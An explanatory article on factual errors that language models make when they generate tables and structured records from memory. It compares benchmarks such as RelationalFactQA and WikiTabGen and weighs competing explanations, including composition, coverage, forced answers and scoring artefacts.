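# Factual errors of language models in tables and records compared with free-form answers

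## How a table can show errors that single questions miss

Developers usually measure how well a large language model recalls facts without looking them up by asking short questions that each have one answer, such as a date, a name or a number. Users often want a table of countries with several figures for each, a completed form, or a database record. A model that does well on the short questions can do worse on these tasks, and it sometimes gets a fact wrong in a table that it gets right when asked for it alone. In *RelationalFactQA*, a benchmark for tables that models write from memory, Satriani, Veltri and colleagues (2025) say such errors "remain latent in point-wise QA", meaning that tests with one question per fact do not reveal them.

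### The same facts in three kinds of answer

In short question answering, each question asks for one fact and stands on its own. For example, a tester can ask for the areas of three US counties, Los Angeles, Cook and Maricopa, starting a new conversation for each. The correct answers are 4,751 square miles for Los Angeles, 1,635 for Cook and 9,224 for Maricopa.

The tester could instead ask for a paragraph about the three counties. A model might write that Maricopa County, in Arizona, covers more than 9,000 square miles, that Los Angeles County is about half that size, and that Cook County, which contains Chicago, is by far the smallest of the three. These statements are all true. The paragraph omits all three exact figures, but few readers would count that as a mistake. In a free-form answer, a model can state some facts, hedge others and omit the rest.

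A table of the same facts might come out like this:

| County | State | Area in square miles |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | Illinois | 1,635 |
| Los Angeles | California | 4,751 |
| Maricopa | Arizona | 8,500 |

The last figure is wrong. The example comes from Satriani and colleagues, who report that the model gave the correct 9,224 when they asked for Maricopa's area by itself.

The table is a structured output, an answer that has to fit a fixed layout. Database records and JSON objects are structured outputs too. A JSON object is text in which each value follows the name of its field. The schema describes the layout by specifying which fields exist, what type of value each one takes, and which of them the model must fill. This table has three fields, two for text and one for a number. Each row (database researchers say "tuple") holds all the values for one county, each column (or "attribute")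 holds one property for all the counties, and each cell holds a single value.

The key is the column, or set of columns, whose values identify a row. In a table of all U.S. counties, the name alone could not be the key, because Illinois, Georgia and Minnesota each have a Cook County, but name and state together could. A mistake in the key does more damage than a mistake elsewhere because it can make the other values in the row wrong. If a row lists the area of Cook County, Illinois, as 1,635 square miles and the model writes "Minnesota" instead of "Illinois", the row describes a different county and the area is wrong.

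Some software enforces the schema while the model writes by blocking every token (a word, or a fragment of a word or number) that would break the layout. Engineers call this constrained decoding. It can guarantee that the area cell holds a number, but not that the number is right.

### What short factual tests measure

Parametric knowledge means the facts that a model can produce from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, contrast it with information that a system retrieves from an outside source when answering. Larger models tend to have more parametric knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks models, observes a strong relationship between the size of open-weight models and their accuracy on its own factual test.

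In a closed-book test, the model may use only the knowledge stored in its parameters, so Satriani and colleagues switch off browsing and other tools. If the model could use a search engine, the tester could not tell whether a wrong cell came from a bad search result or from a failure of the model's own recall.

The best-known short-form closed-book test is SimpleQA, which OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) presents as a measure of how well models answer "short, fact-seeking questions". The expected answers average 4.2 tokens, by Satriani and colleagues' count. Google later produced a 1,000-question version, removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting the answer key. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, 22% of this version's answers are dates, 20% people, 19% numbers and 15% places. A second language model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

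Scores on that test rose quickly for a while. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, against 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis relaunched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions from business, law, health, software and other fields, after removing questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on it, at 68%.

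Besides accuracy, that leaderboard reports a net score and a hallucination rate. The net score runs from −100 to 100. It rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, but not refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, and Fable 5.1 has 46. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not fully correct, so a model that declines when it lacks the fact has a low rate. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has 11%.

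If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits the definition, then Fable 5.1 answers about 68 questions in 100 correctly and 22 wrongly, and declines or half-answers the other 10. Gemini 4 Carbon answers about 59 correctly and only 5 wrongly, and declines or half-answers about 37. It could not decline or half-answer those 37 in a table that required a value in every cell.

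### One token at a time

Current language models are mostly autoregressive: they produce text one token after another, and they compute each token from the request plus everything they have written so far. For a request $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$,

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Each factor on the right corresponds to one step of writing. At step $t$, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities. The software then adds that token to the text and begins the next step.

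When a tester asks only for Maricopa's area, the model generates the number from one short question. When it fills in a table, it generates the area after a request for three properties, a description of the layout, two finished rows and the words "Maricopa" and "Arizona". The model's weights are the same in both cases, but the different context changes the probabilities, so the most probable first digit can be a 9 in one case and an 8 in the other. The two answers can therefore differ even when the software always takes the most probable token.

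In ordinary decoding, the model also can't go back and change 8,500 once it has written it, and the figure becomes part of the context for every later cell. If the next column were population density, the model might calculate a wrong density from the wrong area, or it might recall the right density and leave two cells that contradict each other. The layout also fixes the order in which the model must recall facts. In a table written row by row, Maricopa's area has to come straight after its state, even if another order would have made the area easier to produce. Many recent models write out their working before they answer, which lets them draft and check values, but they still generate both the draft and the final table token by token.

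### Three meanings of "latent error"

A latent error is one that short question answering does not show. That description covers three situations with different causes.

In the Maricopa example, the model can give the area correctly when a tester asks for it alone, but it writes a different figure in the table. Satriani and colleagues have this kind of case in mind. Establishing it takes some care, because one right answer is weak evidence that a model can give a fact reliably. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time, and the best score is 92.4%, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. The exam is not purely a test of facts, but the same caution applies to them. If a tester asks for Maricopa's area once and for the table once, the difference may be random variation between answers.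 Repeating both requests would distinguish that variation from an effect of the table.

An error can also stay hidden because nobody asked the question that would reveal it. If someone extends the table to all of the more than 3,000 counties in the United States, the model will probably misstate the areas of some remote, thinly populated ones. It would make the same errors if asked about those counties one at a time, but a test of 1,000 questions on politics, art, sport and other subjects is unlikely to cover them.

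In a paragraph, a model with only a vague idea of Cook County's size can say so or write about Chicago instead. If a table's schema requires a number, the model writes one. How readily models admit such gaps varies widely and depends on the instructions. When Epoch AI gave models the bare SimpleQA Verified questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding a short note saying that the exercise was a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI changed the wording of the question and did not test the layout of the answer, so its result doesn't show how much a required field increases guessing. It does show that a model missing a fact can either say "I don't know" or give a wrong value, with no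 change in what it has stored.

### Five explanations

Researchers have offered, or their experiments suggest, five reasons why structured answers might contain more factual errors than short or free-form ones.

- The *composition explanation*: the model has each fact but loses some of them when it must produce many together.
- The *coverage explanation*: the model never had the fact, and the table asks for facts that short tests do not sample.
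- The *forced-answer explanation*: the schema requires a value where prose would let the model say that it does not know. An escape value, meaning a permitted entry such as null or "insufficient evidence", would let it decline.
- The *format-burden explanation*: producing valid structure while working out the answer makes the answer worse.
- The *scoring explanation*: part of the gap comes from stricter or different scoring of structured answers.

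Composition, coverage and forced answers correspond to the three situations above. The burden of following a format could cause errors even in a table with a single cell. Scoring can produce apparent errors even when the model makes none, and the county table shows how much this can matter.

Eight of the table's nine cells are right. A common measure, cell F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of returned cells that are right) and recall (the share of expected cells that the model returned). Both are 8/9 here, so cell F1 is 0.89. A row score counts only the rows in which every value is right, so the same table scores 2/3, or 0.67. However, the benchmark by Satriani and colleagues accepts any number within 10% of the expected one. The wrong value in the example they use to introduce the problem, 8,500, is just under 8% below the expected 9,224, so their benchmark would accept it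 and the table would score 1 on both measures.

Names cause the opposite problem, in which scorers reject correct answers. El Hamdani and colleagues give the example of a Paris Metro station whose owner is listed in the answer key under the company's full name. A model may answer "RATP Group", which a scorer that requires identical text marks wrong. They also cite an earlier experiment on legal questions in which the F1 score of one small model, Mistral-7B, rose from 7.8% under exact matching to 60.1% when the scorer accepted valid variations. SimpleQA Verified avoids most of these scoring errors by having a language model judge whether the reply contains the right information. Satriani and colleagues compare the text of cells, allowing small differences in spelling, so "RATP Group" could be marked correct in a short-answer test but wrong in a table.

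## Tables written from memory: the RelationalFactQA experiments

The Maricopa error is one table cell from a study that Satriani and colleagues published in May 2025. They gave nine language models 696 questions whose correct answers are tables, and the best model got about a quarter of the rows entirely right. They attribute much of the failure to the difficulty of producing many facts together, and they support this with smaller tests in which they changed only the number or the order of the columns. Accuracy fell sharply in those tests, but most of the loss seems to consist of missing rows. They also did not check across the benchmark whether the models had learned the facts they got wrong.

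### The questions and the prompts

In each of these closed-book tests, the model receives a question and a schema and must return the whole table. Satriani and colleagues expect models to have the same difficulties when they can look up facts, but they did not test this.

The RelationalFactQA researchers collected questions in two ways. First they reviewed 44 databases from three existing collections, Spider, Bird and Galois. They kept the databases whose subjects appear on Wikipedia and dropped questions about prices, user reviews and other things that change or depend on opinion. Then they built new tables from YAGO, a large public database of facts, and used a program to generate questions about them. The generated questions make up 71% of the benchmark. Common subjects include Nobel laureates, chemical elements, airports and video game publishers.

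The average answer has 27 rows and 5.3 columns, or about 135 cells, but a few very long tables, the longest with 904 rows, raise that average. Three quarters of the answers have eight rows or fewer, and at least a quarter have only one, so length cannot explain most of the low scores.

Seven of the nine models have published weights and range from 7 billion to 235 billion parameters. The other two are OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Each model answered the questions in three forms:

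- *Plain language*: an ordinary English question.
- *SQL*: the same question in the standard language for querying databases. For instance, `SELECT name FROM laureates WHERE birth_year = 1937` requests the names of all laureates born in 1937.
- *Two-step*: the model writes out a broader table, and ordinary software then filters, sorts or counts its rows. Satriani and colleagues call this chain-of-thought, although the second step takes place outside the model.

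In all three forms, the prompt includes the schema and tells the model to reply in JSON without comments. After each reply, the software asks for more rows until the model returns an empty object. If a reply is not valid JSON, the software tries to repair it or asks again, and stops if neither works. A table can therefore be missing rows because the model ended it too soon or because the software could not get valid JSON.

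### How the scoring treats rows, years and names

Cell F1 ignores rows, so a correct value counts anywhere in the table. If a model swapped the areas of Cook County and Los Angeles County, its cell F1 would still be 1, but its row score would be 1/3. The row score is a share of the expected rows, so it does not penalise invented extra rows, although Satriani and colleagues write that a score of 1 requires the right number of rows.

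RelationalFactQA reduces every date to its year to handle it as a number, and it mentions no exception for years to its 10% tolerance on numbers. Ten per cent of 1937 is about 194, so if the tolerance applies to years, a model could be wrong about a laureate's birth year by more than a century and still have the cell marked correct.

For text, the scorer allows differences of up to 10% of the length of the expected answer. RelationalFactQA gives "Bill Clinton" and "Bill J. Clinton" as a pair that the scorer should accept, but the pair would fail under the rule as described. The names differ by three characters, counting the space, which is 20% of the longer name and 25% of the shorter one.

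### A quarter of the rows, two thirds of the cells

Satriani and colleagues report that even the best models do not exceed 25% factual accuracy, as measured by the row score. When asked in plain language, GPT-4.1 had a row score of 0.247 and a cell F1 of 0.654 on the same tables. The row score is lower partly because one wrong cell makes the whole row count as wrong.

| Model | Plain language: cell F1 | Plain language: row score | SQL: cell F1 | SQL: row score | Two-step: cell F1 | Two-step: row score |
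|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.440 | 0.076 | 0.346 | 0.042 | 0.477 | 0.090 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.487 | 0.085 | 0.459 | 0.079 | 0.503 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.481 | 0.155 | 0.332 | 0.110 | 0.585 | 0.127 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.557 | 0.107 | 0.571 | 0.123 | 0.594 | 0.106 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.620 | 0.155 | 0.677 | 0.157 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 0.606 | 0.150 | 0.600 | 0.142 | 0.646 | 0.168 |
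| Qwen3 235B | 0.613 | 0.225 | 0.595 | 0.185 | 0.651 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.537 | 0.115 | 0.417 | 0.055 | 0.638 | 0.120 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.654 | 0.247 | 0.388 | 0.096 | 0.693 | 0.174 |

Larger models generally do better, but the form of the question can matter as much as model size. GPT-4.1 has the best scores when the questions are in plain language, but it scores below five of the seven open models on each measure when the same questions, with the same expected answers, are written in SQL. Llama 3.3 scores almost the same in both forms. A low score can therefore mean that a model had the facts but handled the prompt badly.

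Satriani and colleagues report slightly higher scores with SQL than with plain language for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3, although they write that plain language does better for every model. They also give the average of GPT-4.1's two SQL scores as 0.302 in their main results and as 0.242, the correct value, in an appendix.

The two-step method raises cell F1 for all nine models but the row score for only six. GPT-4.1 has the largest drop in row score, from 0.247 to 0.174, which may be partly because the software can't yet combine several tables, as 67 of the questions require. On those questions, the average of GPT-4.1's two scores falls from 0.461 in plain language to 0.091 with the two-step method. GPT-4.1 is the only model whose overall average is lower with the two-step method, but on the other 629 questions its average works out at about 0.47 with that method and 0.45 in plain language.

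### Conditions and extra columns

Ten questions set no condition on which rows the table should include. On these, GPT-4.1's two scores average 0.995 with the two-step method, so it wrote nearly every row completely and correctly. The average is 0.845 with the questions in plain language and 0.399 with them in SQL. With no condition to apply, the software has little to do in the second step, so the gap between 0.399 and 0.995 probably comes from the prompts. The instruction in the SQL prompt is to "list the results" of a query, while the one in the two-step prompt is to populate the table "with actual values".

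GPT-4.1 could evidently assemble some complete tables from memory almost without error, though this result rests on only ten questions. The other models for which Satriani and colleagues give this breakdown score lower. Qwen3 averages 0.694 with the two-step method and Llama 3.3 averages 0.595. On questions with a numerical condition, GPT-4.1's average falls to between 0.38 and 0.39, both in plain language and with the two-step method.

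A condition such as "born after 1937" makes the task harder because the model must decide whether a person belongs in the table before it writes the name. That decision depends on the birth year, which may come later in the row or not appear at all. A mistake leaves out a correct row or adds a wrong one. Satriani and colleagues suggest having the model write out all the rows, then using ordinary software to apply the numerical conditions.

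RelationalFactQA also compares narrow tables with wide ones. Beyond about three columns, the row score generally falls as the number of columns grows, while cell F1 stays fairly level and even rises for some models, including Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2. This suggests that extra columns don't make models worse at recalling each value. But the comparison can't confirm this, because the wide and narrow tables answer different questions. The extra columns might hold easier facts, or values that repeat from row to row.

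### Adding columns to the same table

To isolate the effect of the number of columns, Satriani and colleagues compiled a table of the 23 footballers in Italy's squad at the 2016 European Championship. It has 57 columns: surname, date of birth and shirt number, followed by club, appearances, goals, assists, yellow cards and red cards for each of nine seasons. They first asked for the surnames alone, then for surnames and dates of birth, and so on up to all 57 columns. They scored only the surnames each time.

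GPT-4.1 scored an F1 of 1.0 when it had to list only surnames. When the request covered 53 columns, its F1 on surnames fell to 0.516. Both requests used the two-step prompt, which had produced the best results in the main benchmark. RelationalFactQA reports similar trends for other models and prompts. The surnames being scored were the same in both requests, so missing knowledge of them can't explain the drop.

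GPT-4.1's F1 score of 0.516 suggests that it most likely named eight players correctly and left out the other 15. If a model returns $m$ surnames for this squad of 23 and $c$ of them are correct, its F1 is $2c/(23+m)$. Eight correct surnames and no wrong ones give 16/31, which is 0.516. The only other whole-number solution is 16 correct surnames out of 39, an implausible list for a squad of this size.

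The model may have stopped early, or its output may have been cut off. A table with 23 rows and 53 columns has 1,219 cells, and JSON repeats the field name with each value, which makes the output long. Satriani and colleagues mention that models often produced broken JSON because they had reached their maximum output length, but do not report whether that happened here.

A second test with the same squad always asked for 30 columns and moved the surname from first place to last, one position at a time. GPT-4.1 and the other models had the same number of cells to write each time, so output length can't explain any difference in accuracy. Accuracy on surnames was highest when the surname came first, and it fell as the surname moved towards the middle.

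A likely reason is that the surname is the key, which identifies the player. When it comes fifteenth, the model must first write 14 facts, perhaps including a date of birth and several seasons of goals, about a player it hasn't yet named. Putting the key first in the schema could avoid this problem.

These results do not match the paper's introduction, where Satriani and colleagues write that accuracy on one column falls linearly from 1.0 to 0.2 as the number of columns grows from one to fifty, "regardless of the target attribute's position". The 0.2 figure could come from a model other than GPT-4.1, but the claim about position contradicts their own experiment.

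RelationalFactQA also reports a test on US counties, using a model it does not name. The model gave nearly perfect results when asked for only the county and state. When the request also included the area, it returned only 51 of the 3,246 expected rows. Three of those rows paired a county with the wrong state, and 40 had a wrong area.

At most 11 of the 51 areas were right, but the 3,195 missing rows outnumbered the rows with wrong areas by about 80 to 1. The model had just listed nearly all the counties, so it could evidently produce their names. It may have stopped when the software prompted it for more rows, or the software may have stopped after a formatting error. The model may also have left out counties whose areas it could not recall, since the prompt gave it no way to leave a single cell blank. If so, it was probably not very selective, because it still gave 40 wrong areas.

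Satriani and colleagues do not report asking for those 40 areas one at a time. Some may be cases like Maricopa, and others may be areas the model never learned. The column's ambiguity could explain a few more, because a county's area can include or exclude its lakes and coastal waters.

### What was wrong with 100 of GPT-4.1's answers

Satriani and colleagues also examined 100 questions on which GPT-4.1 did not get a perfect score with any of the three prompts. They sorted the problems into six types. A question could have several problems, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

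| Problem | Share of the 100 questions | Example or pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Right value in different words | 43% | "USA" where the answer key has "United States of America" |
| Misunderstood column | 41% | The Greek roots of the word "hydrogen" where the key gives the element's origin as "primordial" |
| Missing rows | 30% | Mostly questions with conditions such as "greater than" |
| Extra rows | 13% | People born in various years, all listed with the birth year in the question |
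| No rows at all | 4% | An extreme case of missing rows |
| Wrong total or count | 1% | A calculation from incorrect rows |

The most common problem is that the scorer marks correct values as wrong. The next most common is that the model misunderstands what a column should contain. It misunderstood "origin" as a column, for example, but not when the question used it as a condition, such as by asking for elements whose origin is primordial.

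Both problems can lower the row score far more than they lower cell F1. Suppose a model fills in a nine-column table of chemical elements and gets eight columns right in every row, but gives etymologies in the "origin" column. Every row then counts as wrong, even though eight ninths of the cells are right. The same happens if the scorer rejects "s" for "s-block" throughout a column, a mismatch that Satriani and colleagues found in these answers.

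None of the six error types is a wrong value in an otherwise correct row, as in the Maricopa example. This may be partly because a question qualified only if all three prompts had failed. An unclear column name or a strict scorer is likely to cause trouble under every prompt, whereas a random slip of memory might occur under only one. The shares therefore probably overstate how much of GPT-4.1's total loss comes from scoring and misunderstood columns, but they still make it hard to treat the 0.247 as a measure of how often the model knows a row of facts.

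### The case for the composition explanation

Satriani and colleagues conclude, mainly from cases like Maricopa, that the main problem is often difficulty "composing" individual facts into a larger structure rather than missing knowledge.

RelationalFactQA proposes several possible reasons for models' errors in tables. To write a table, a model must recall many facts, put each in the right place, and keep to every condition in the question. The paper suggests that this strains the model's effective "working memory", meaning its ability to maintain attention to all these requirements. Errors can also build up from token to token, as they do in long passages of prose. Extra rows and extra columns add to the difficulty in different ways. The paper argues that current models hold many separate facts but cannot reliably combine them into tables.

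The squad tests support this best. GPT-4.1 listed all 23 surnames when it had nothing else to write, but missed many of them when it had to write more. The position test shows that table length isn't the whole explanation. Neither result depends on the margin of error allowed for numbers or on a doubtful reading of a column.

The evidence that models know the facts they get wrong is weaker. The benchmark has roughly 94,000 expected cells, but Satriani and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong ones a model could have filled in correctly if asked about them separately. They state that this happens often and give the example of Maricopa. Their other evidence is that the facts are on Wikipedia, which makes it likely that the models saw them in training but doesn't show that they learned them. Berkovitch, Glickman and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison by asking models to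 write tables both whole and cell by cell.

Comparing famous subjects with obscure ones could test the coverage explanation, since models are more likely to have learned facts about famous ones. Satriani and colleagues counted the Wikipedia pages that link to the subjects of each question, and they say in a footnote that popularity made no difference. In the introduction, however, they list "less common facts" among the things that worsen performance. They give no figures for either statement.

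*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues, based on questions about single facts from Wikipedia, that recall is the main obstacle to factual accuracy. If so, a model can fail to produce a fact it has stored even when it doesn't have to fill in a table. A model might then get a table cell wrong but answer a separate question about the same fact correctly because it recalls that fact only some of the time.

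Two features of the prompts could also explain the results. Every prompt requires JSON, so the experiments can't separate the difficulty of recalling many facts from the difficulty of writing them in that format. The prompts also forbid comments and provide no way to mark a cell as unknown, so a model without a reliable answer for one cell has to guess or drop the row.

### Omissions without any facts to recall

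Models may leave out rows partly because they have trouble listing items, regardless of what they know. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists of words and a simple rule, such as having a double letter. The models either judged one word at a time or wrote out all the words that fit the rule. Every word was in the prompt, so neither task required the models to recall facts about the world.

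The models did much worse at listing the whole set than at judging single words. In the Qwen2.5 family, F1 for judging single words rose from 0.60 in the smallest model to 0.77 in the largest, while F1 for listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48. After each item in a list, a model either writes another or stops, and stopping too early leaves out all the remaining items. Chen and colleagues found that omissions were the main error across their experiments.

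This fits the counties test, in which the model had just shown that it could name the missing counties. It supports a version of the composition explanation in which models lose items because they have to produce a whole set. But the problem may be easy to fix in some cases, since the difference between GPT-5.1's two F1 scores on this kind of task shrank from 0.259 to 0.008 when the model could reason before answering. Most of the models in the RelationalFactQA experiments wrote their tables without reasoning first, so newer models might leave out far fewer rows.

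### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published RelationalFactQA scores for newer models. The closest equivalent is *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), which tested 34 models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, all from Wikipedia tables. Some questions require only names. Others also require details, such as who received each award nomination and whether they won, so each item is much like a table row. An item counts as correct only if the requested details are correct too, so the score is closer to a row score than to cell F1.

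GPT-5.4 scored 36.5 out of 100, the best result without extended reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.7 with reasoning. Every model scored lower on questions that ask for details. GPT-5.4 scored 44.5 on lists of names and 24.9 on lists with details, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.7 on lists of names and 50.3 on lists with details.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran then gave nine of the models the Wikipedia page that contained the answer, and their scores rose by 34 to 65 points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 43.0 to 86.0 on lists of names and from 22.4 to 82.8 on lists with details, so the gap between the two kinds of question shrank from about 21 points to about 3. When given the facts, this model had little trouble selecting them and arranging them into rows. The smallest model, Ministral 3 3B, still scored 15 points lower on lists with details than on lists of names, even with the page.

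For the stronger models, the layout itself is not the main obstacle. A narrower form of the composition explanation is still possible, because a model with the page in front of it no longer has to recall many facts at once. The experiment can't distinguish facts that a model never learned from facts that it could have recalled one at a time. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that longer lists differed only modestly in difficulty from shorter ones, which counts somewhat against the idea that each additional fact makes the others harder to recall. However, their longest lists have ten items, while the table in which GPT-4.1 lost most of the Italian squad has more than a thousand cells.

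## Asking for a table whole, by row or by cell: WikiTabGen

Satriani and colleagues concluded from cases like Maricopa that models usually know the facts they get wrong in tables. If so, asking for each cell separately should correct most of the errors. Berkovitch, Glickman and colleagues (2024) ran an early direct test of this in *Generating Tables from the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, asking four models for the same tables whole, one row at a time and one cell at a time. Their 2025 workshop version, which has the same title, covers eight models, all from 2024 or earlier. Separate requests helped some models list more rows but did little to correct the values in them. The model with the best scores did worse when asked for one cell at a time.

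### One long jumper, three ways of asking

The WikiTabGen benchmark has 119 tables from Wikipedia. Berkovitch and colleagues used 19 of them to develop their prompts and the other 100 to test the models. The test tables average 77.5 rows, 6.9 columns and 453 cells, so they are much larger than most tables in RelationalFactQA. On average, 62% of a table's columns hold numbers or dates.

One table lists the results of the long jumper Susen Tiedtke from 1987 to 2000. It has ten rows, including these four:

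| Competition | Year | Venue | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Junior Championships | 1987 | Birmingham, England | 3 |
| World Indoor Championships | 1993 | Toronto, Canada | 2 |
| World Championships | 1993 | Stuttgart, Germany | 9 |
| Olympic Games | 2000 | Sydney, Australia | 5 |

The key is the year and the competition together, because Tiedtke competed in two championships in 1993. The three methods work as follows:

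- *Whole table*: one prompt gives the description and the four column names, and the model returns all the rows.
- *By row*: the first prompt asks only for the keys, which here means every year and competition. For each key that comes back, a new prompt asks for the complete row. If the model lists all ten competitions, this takes 11 prompts.
- *By cell*: the first prompt is the same. For each key, one new prompt then asks for the venue and another for the position, which makes 21 prompts in all.

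A table with 78 rows and seven columns, one of them the key, would take one prompt, 79 prompts or 469 prompts.

The follow-up prompts go to a separate instance of the model. A wrong venue can influence the position when the model works by row, because it writes both values in the same reply, but not when it works by cell, because each value has its own prompt. Both methods require the model to produce the list of keys in one go, and mistakes in that list carry over. If it lists a competition that Tiedtke never entered, the model is then prompted for her position in it. None of the prompts mentions the option of leaving a value blank.

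### Most of the gain is in the rows

To score a table, the software matches each returned row to the reference row with the same key, then compares the remaining cells. A correct venue therefore gets no credit if the year or competition in its key is wrong. Numbers must be within 0.1% of the expected value, whereas Satriani and colleagues allow 10%. The overall F1 covers every cell, and the non-key F1 leaves out the key columns.

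In the 2024 preprint, GPT-4 had the highest scores of the four models. Its overall F1 was 17.5% for whole tables, 19.6% by row and 18.6% by cell. Its non-key F1 was 11.5%, 12.2% and 11.1% respectively, so it did slightly worse on non-key cells when each had its own prompt. Berkovitch and colleagues give no margins of error, and with 100 tables, differences of about one point may be due to chance.

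The 2025 version adds a more lenient way of comparing the non-key cells. It converts each value into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and accepts the model's value if the two lists are similar enough. These are the F1 scores, in per cent, of the four best models under that rule:

| Model | Overall: whole | Overall: by row | Overall: by cell | Non-key: whole | Non-key: by row | Non-key: by cell |
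|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.4 | 21.6 | 20.2 | 13.3 | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 17.9 | 23.1 | 22.5 | 12.9 | 16.8 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.1 | 20.5 | 19.4 | 16.0 | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25.4 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 15.9 | 12.3 |

Splitting the request helped the two GPT models and hurt the two Llama models. All four scored lower when asked by cell than when asked by row.

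GPT-4o gained the most, and its gain came from listing more rows. It found 35.8% of the expected keys when it wrote whole tables and 53.9% when the first prompt asked only for keys. This resembles the Italian squad test, in which GPT-4.1 missed many surnames when it also had to write other columns. To that extent, WikiTabGen supports the composition explanation.

The pattern is different for the values within the rows. A non-key cell can count as correct only if its row has the right key, so dividing non-key recall by key recall gives a rough estimate of how often a model got a cell right in the rows it had identified. For GPT-4o, the estimate is 31% with whole tables and 29% by cell. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is 40% with whole tables and 23% by cell. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B also have their lowest estimates by cell. Part of the difference may arise because models list fewer rows when they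 write the whole table, and those may be the rows they know best. Still, there is no sign here that models fail to give many facts in a table that they can recall when asked for one cell.

### Supplying the correct keys

Berkovitch and colleagues also gave the models the correct keys and asked for the rest of each row. In the preprint, this raised GPT-4's non-key F1 from 12.2% to 23.9%. The later version reports similar increases under exact matching:

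| Model | Non-key F1 with the model's own keys | Non-key F1 with correct keys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 11.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 13.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.2% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 14.1% | 30.9% |

The scores roughly double when the correct keys are supplied, which Berkovitch and colleagues attribute to the software pairing more rows with the reference table. The preprint's figures for GPT-4 support this. With its own keys, GPT-4 found 55.8% of the rows and 12.3% of the non-key cells, or about 22% of the non-key cells in the rows it found. With every key supplied, it got about 24% of the non-key cells right. The doubling is therefore not evidence that a correct key makes the other facts in a row easier to recall.

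GPT-4 could therefore fill in the rows it had missed about as well as the others. By omitting the missed rows, it left out some facts it could have produced, as the composition explanation predicts. Some of these rows may not have been missing, because a competition listed under a slightly different name counts as a different key.

Even with the right key and only one row to write, the models got between 69% and 77% of the non-key cells wrong, a larger loss than the one the correction removed. Lenient matching would lower the error rate somewhat. If it raised these scores in the same proportion as it raised the scores with the models' own keys, the models would get 30% to 35% of the cells right.

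Single-cell prompts with the correct keys would be an even better test, since the model would not have to list the keys or generate the rest of the row. Berkovitch and colleagues say they also ran this version, but they publish scores only for the row-by-row one.

### Larger, more numerical and more obscure tables

When the models wrote whole tables, F1 fell as the number of cells grew. In the preprint, the three methods performed about equally well on tables of up to 500 cells, and both split methods did better than whole-table generation on larger ones. In the later version, Llama 3.1 405B did better with whole tables than by row at 100 to 250 cells, but better by row on larger tables. Averages over all 100 tables therefore don't show the benefit of splitting the largest ones, where a model has the most chances to stop early or lose its place.

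Tables with a larger share of numerical columns also had lower scores. The models listed the rows of these tables about as well as those of other tables, but were less likely to give the right figures in the non-key cells. The 0.1% tolerance accounts for some of this, since a population given correctly to the nearest thousand can still be marked wrong.

As the coverage explanation predicts, the models generally did better on tables from popular Wikipedia pages, both in listing the rows and in filling them in. Berkovitch and colleagues measured popularity by monthly page views, which average 8,449 for the test tables and about 500 for the page with Tiedtke's results. Scores dipped slightly for the most popular pages, some of which contain census tables full of figures.

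Popular and obscure tables can differ in other ways, such as length. In June 2025, Satriani, Veltri and colleagues made a better-matched comparison in *Logical and Physical Optimizations for SQL Query Execution over Large Language Models*. They put 13 questions about presidents of the United States to Llama 3.1 70B, then the same 13 about presidents of Venezuela. They scored each answer by averaging cell F1, a row score and a measure of whether the number of rows was right. When the model first listed the keys and then filled in one cell at a time, it scored 0.733 for the United States and 0.411 for Venezuela. The columns and the method were the same, so the layout can't explain the gap. The result appears to conflict with the footnote in the RelationalFactQA paper, by several of the same researchers, which says that popularity made no difference.

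### Did the models lack the facts?

Requests for single cells mostly failed to recover the facts that models missed when writing a whole table. This suggests that the models lacked the knowledge, rather than losing facts they knew while writing a large table, and the effect of popularity supports the same explanation. Satriani and colleagues concluded the opposite from RelationalFactQA. Other experiments test coverage on a much larger scale by having a model write out an entire knowledge base.

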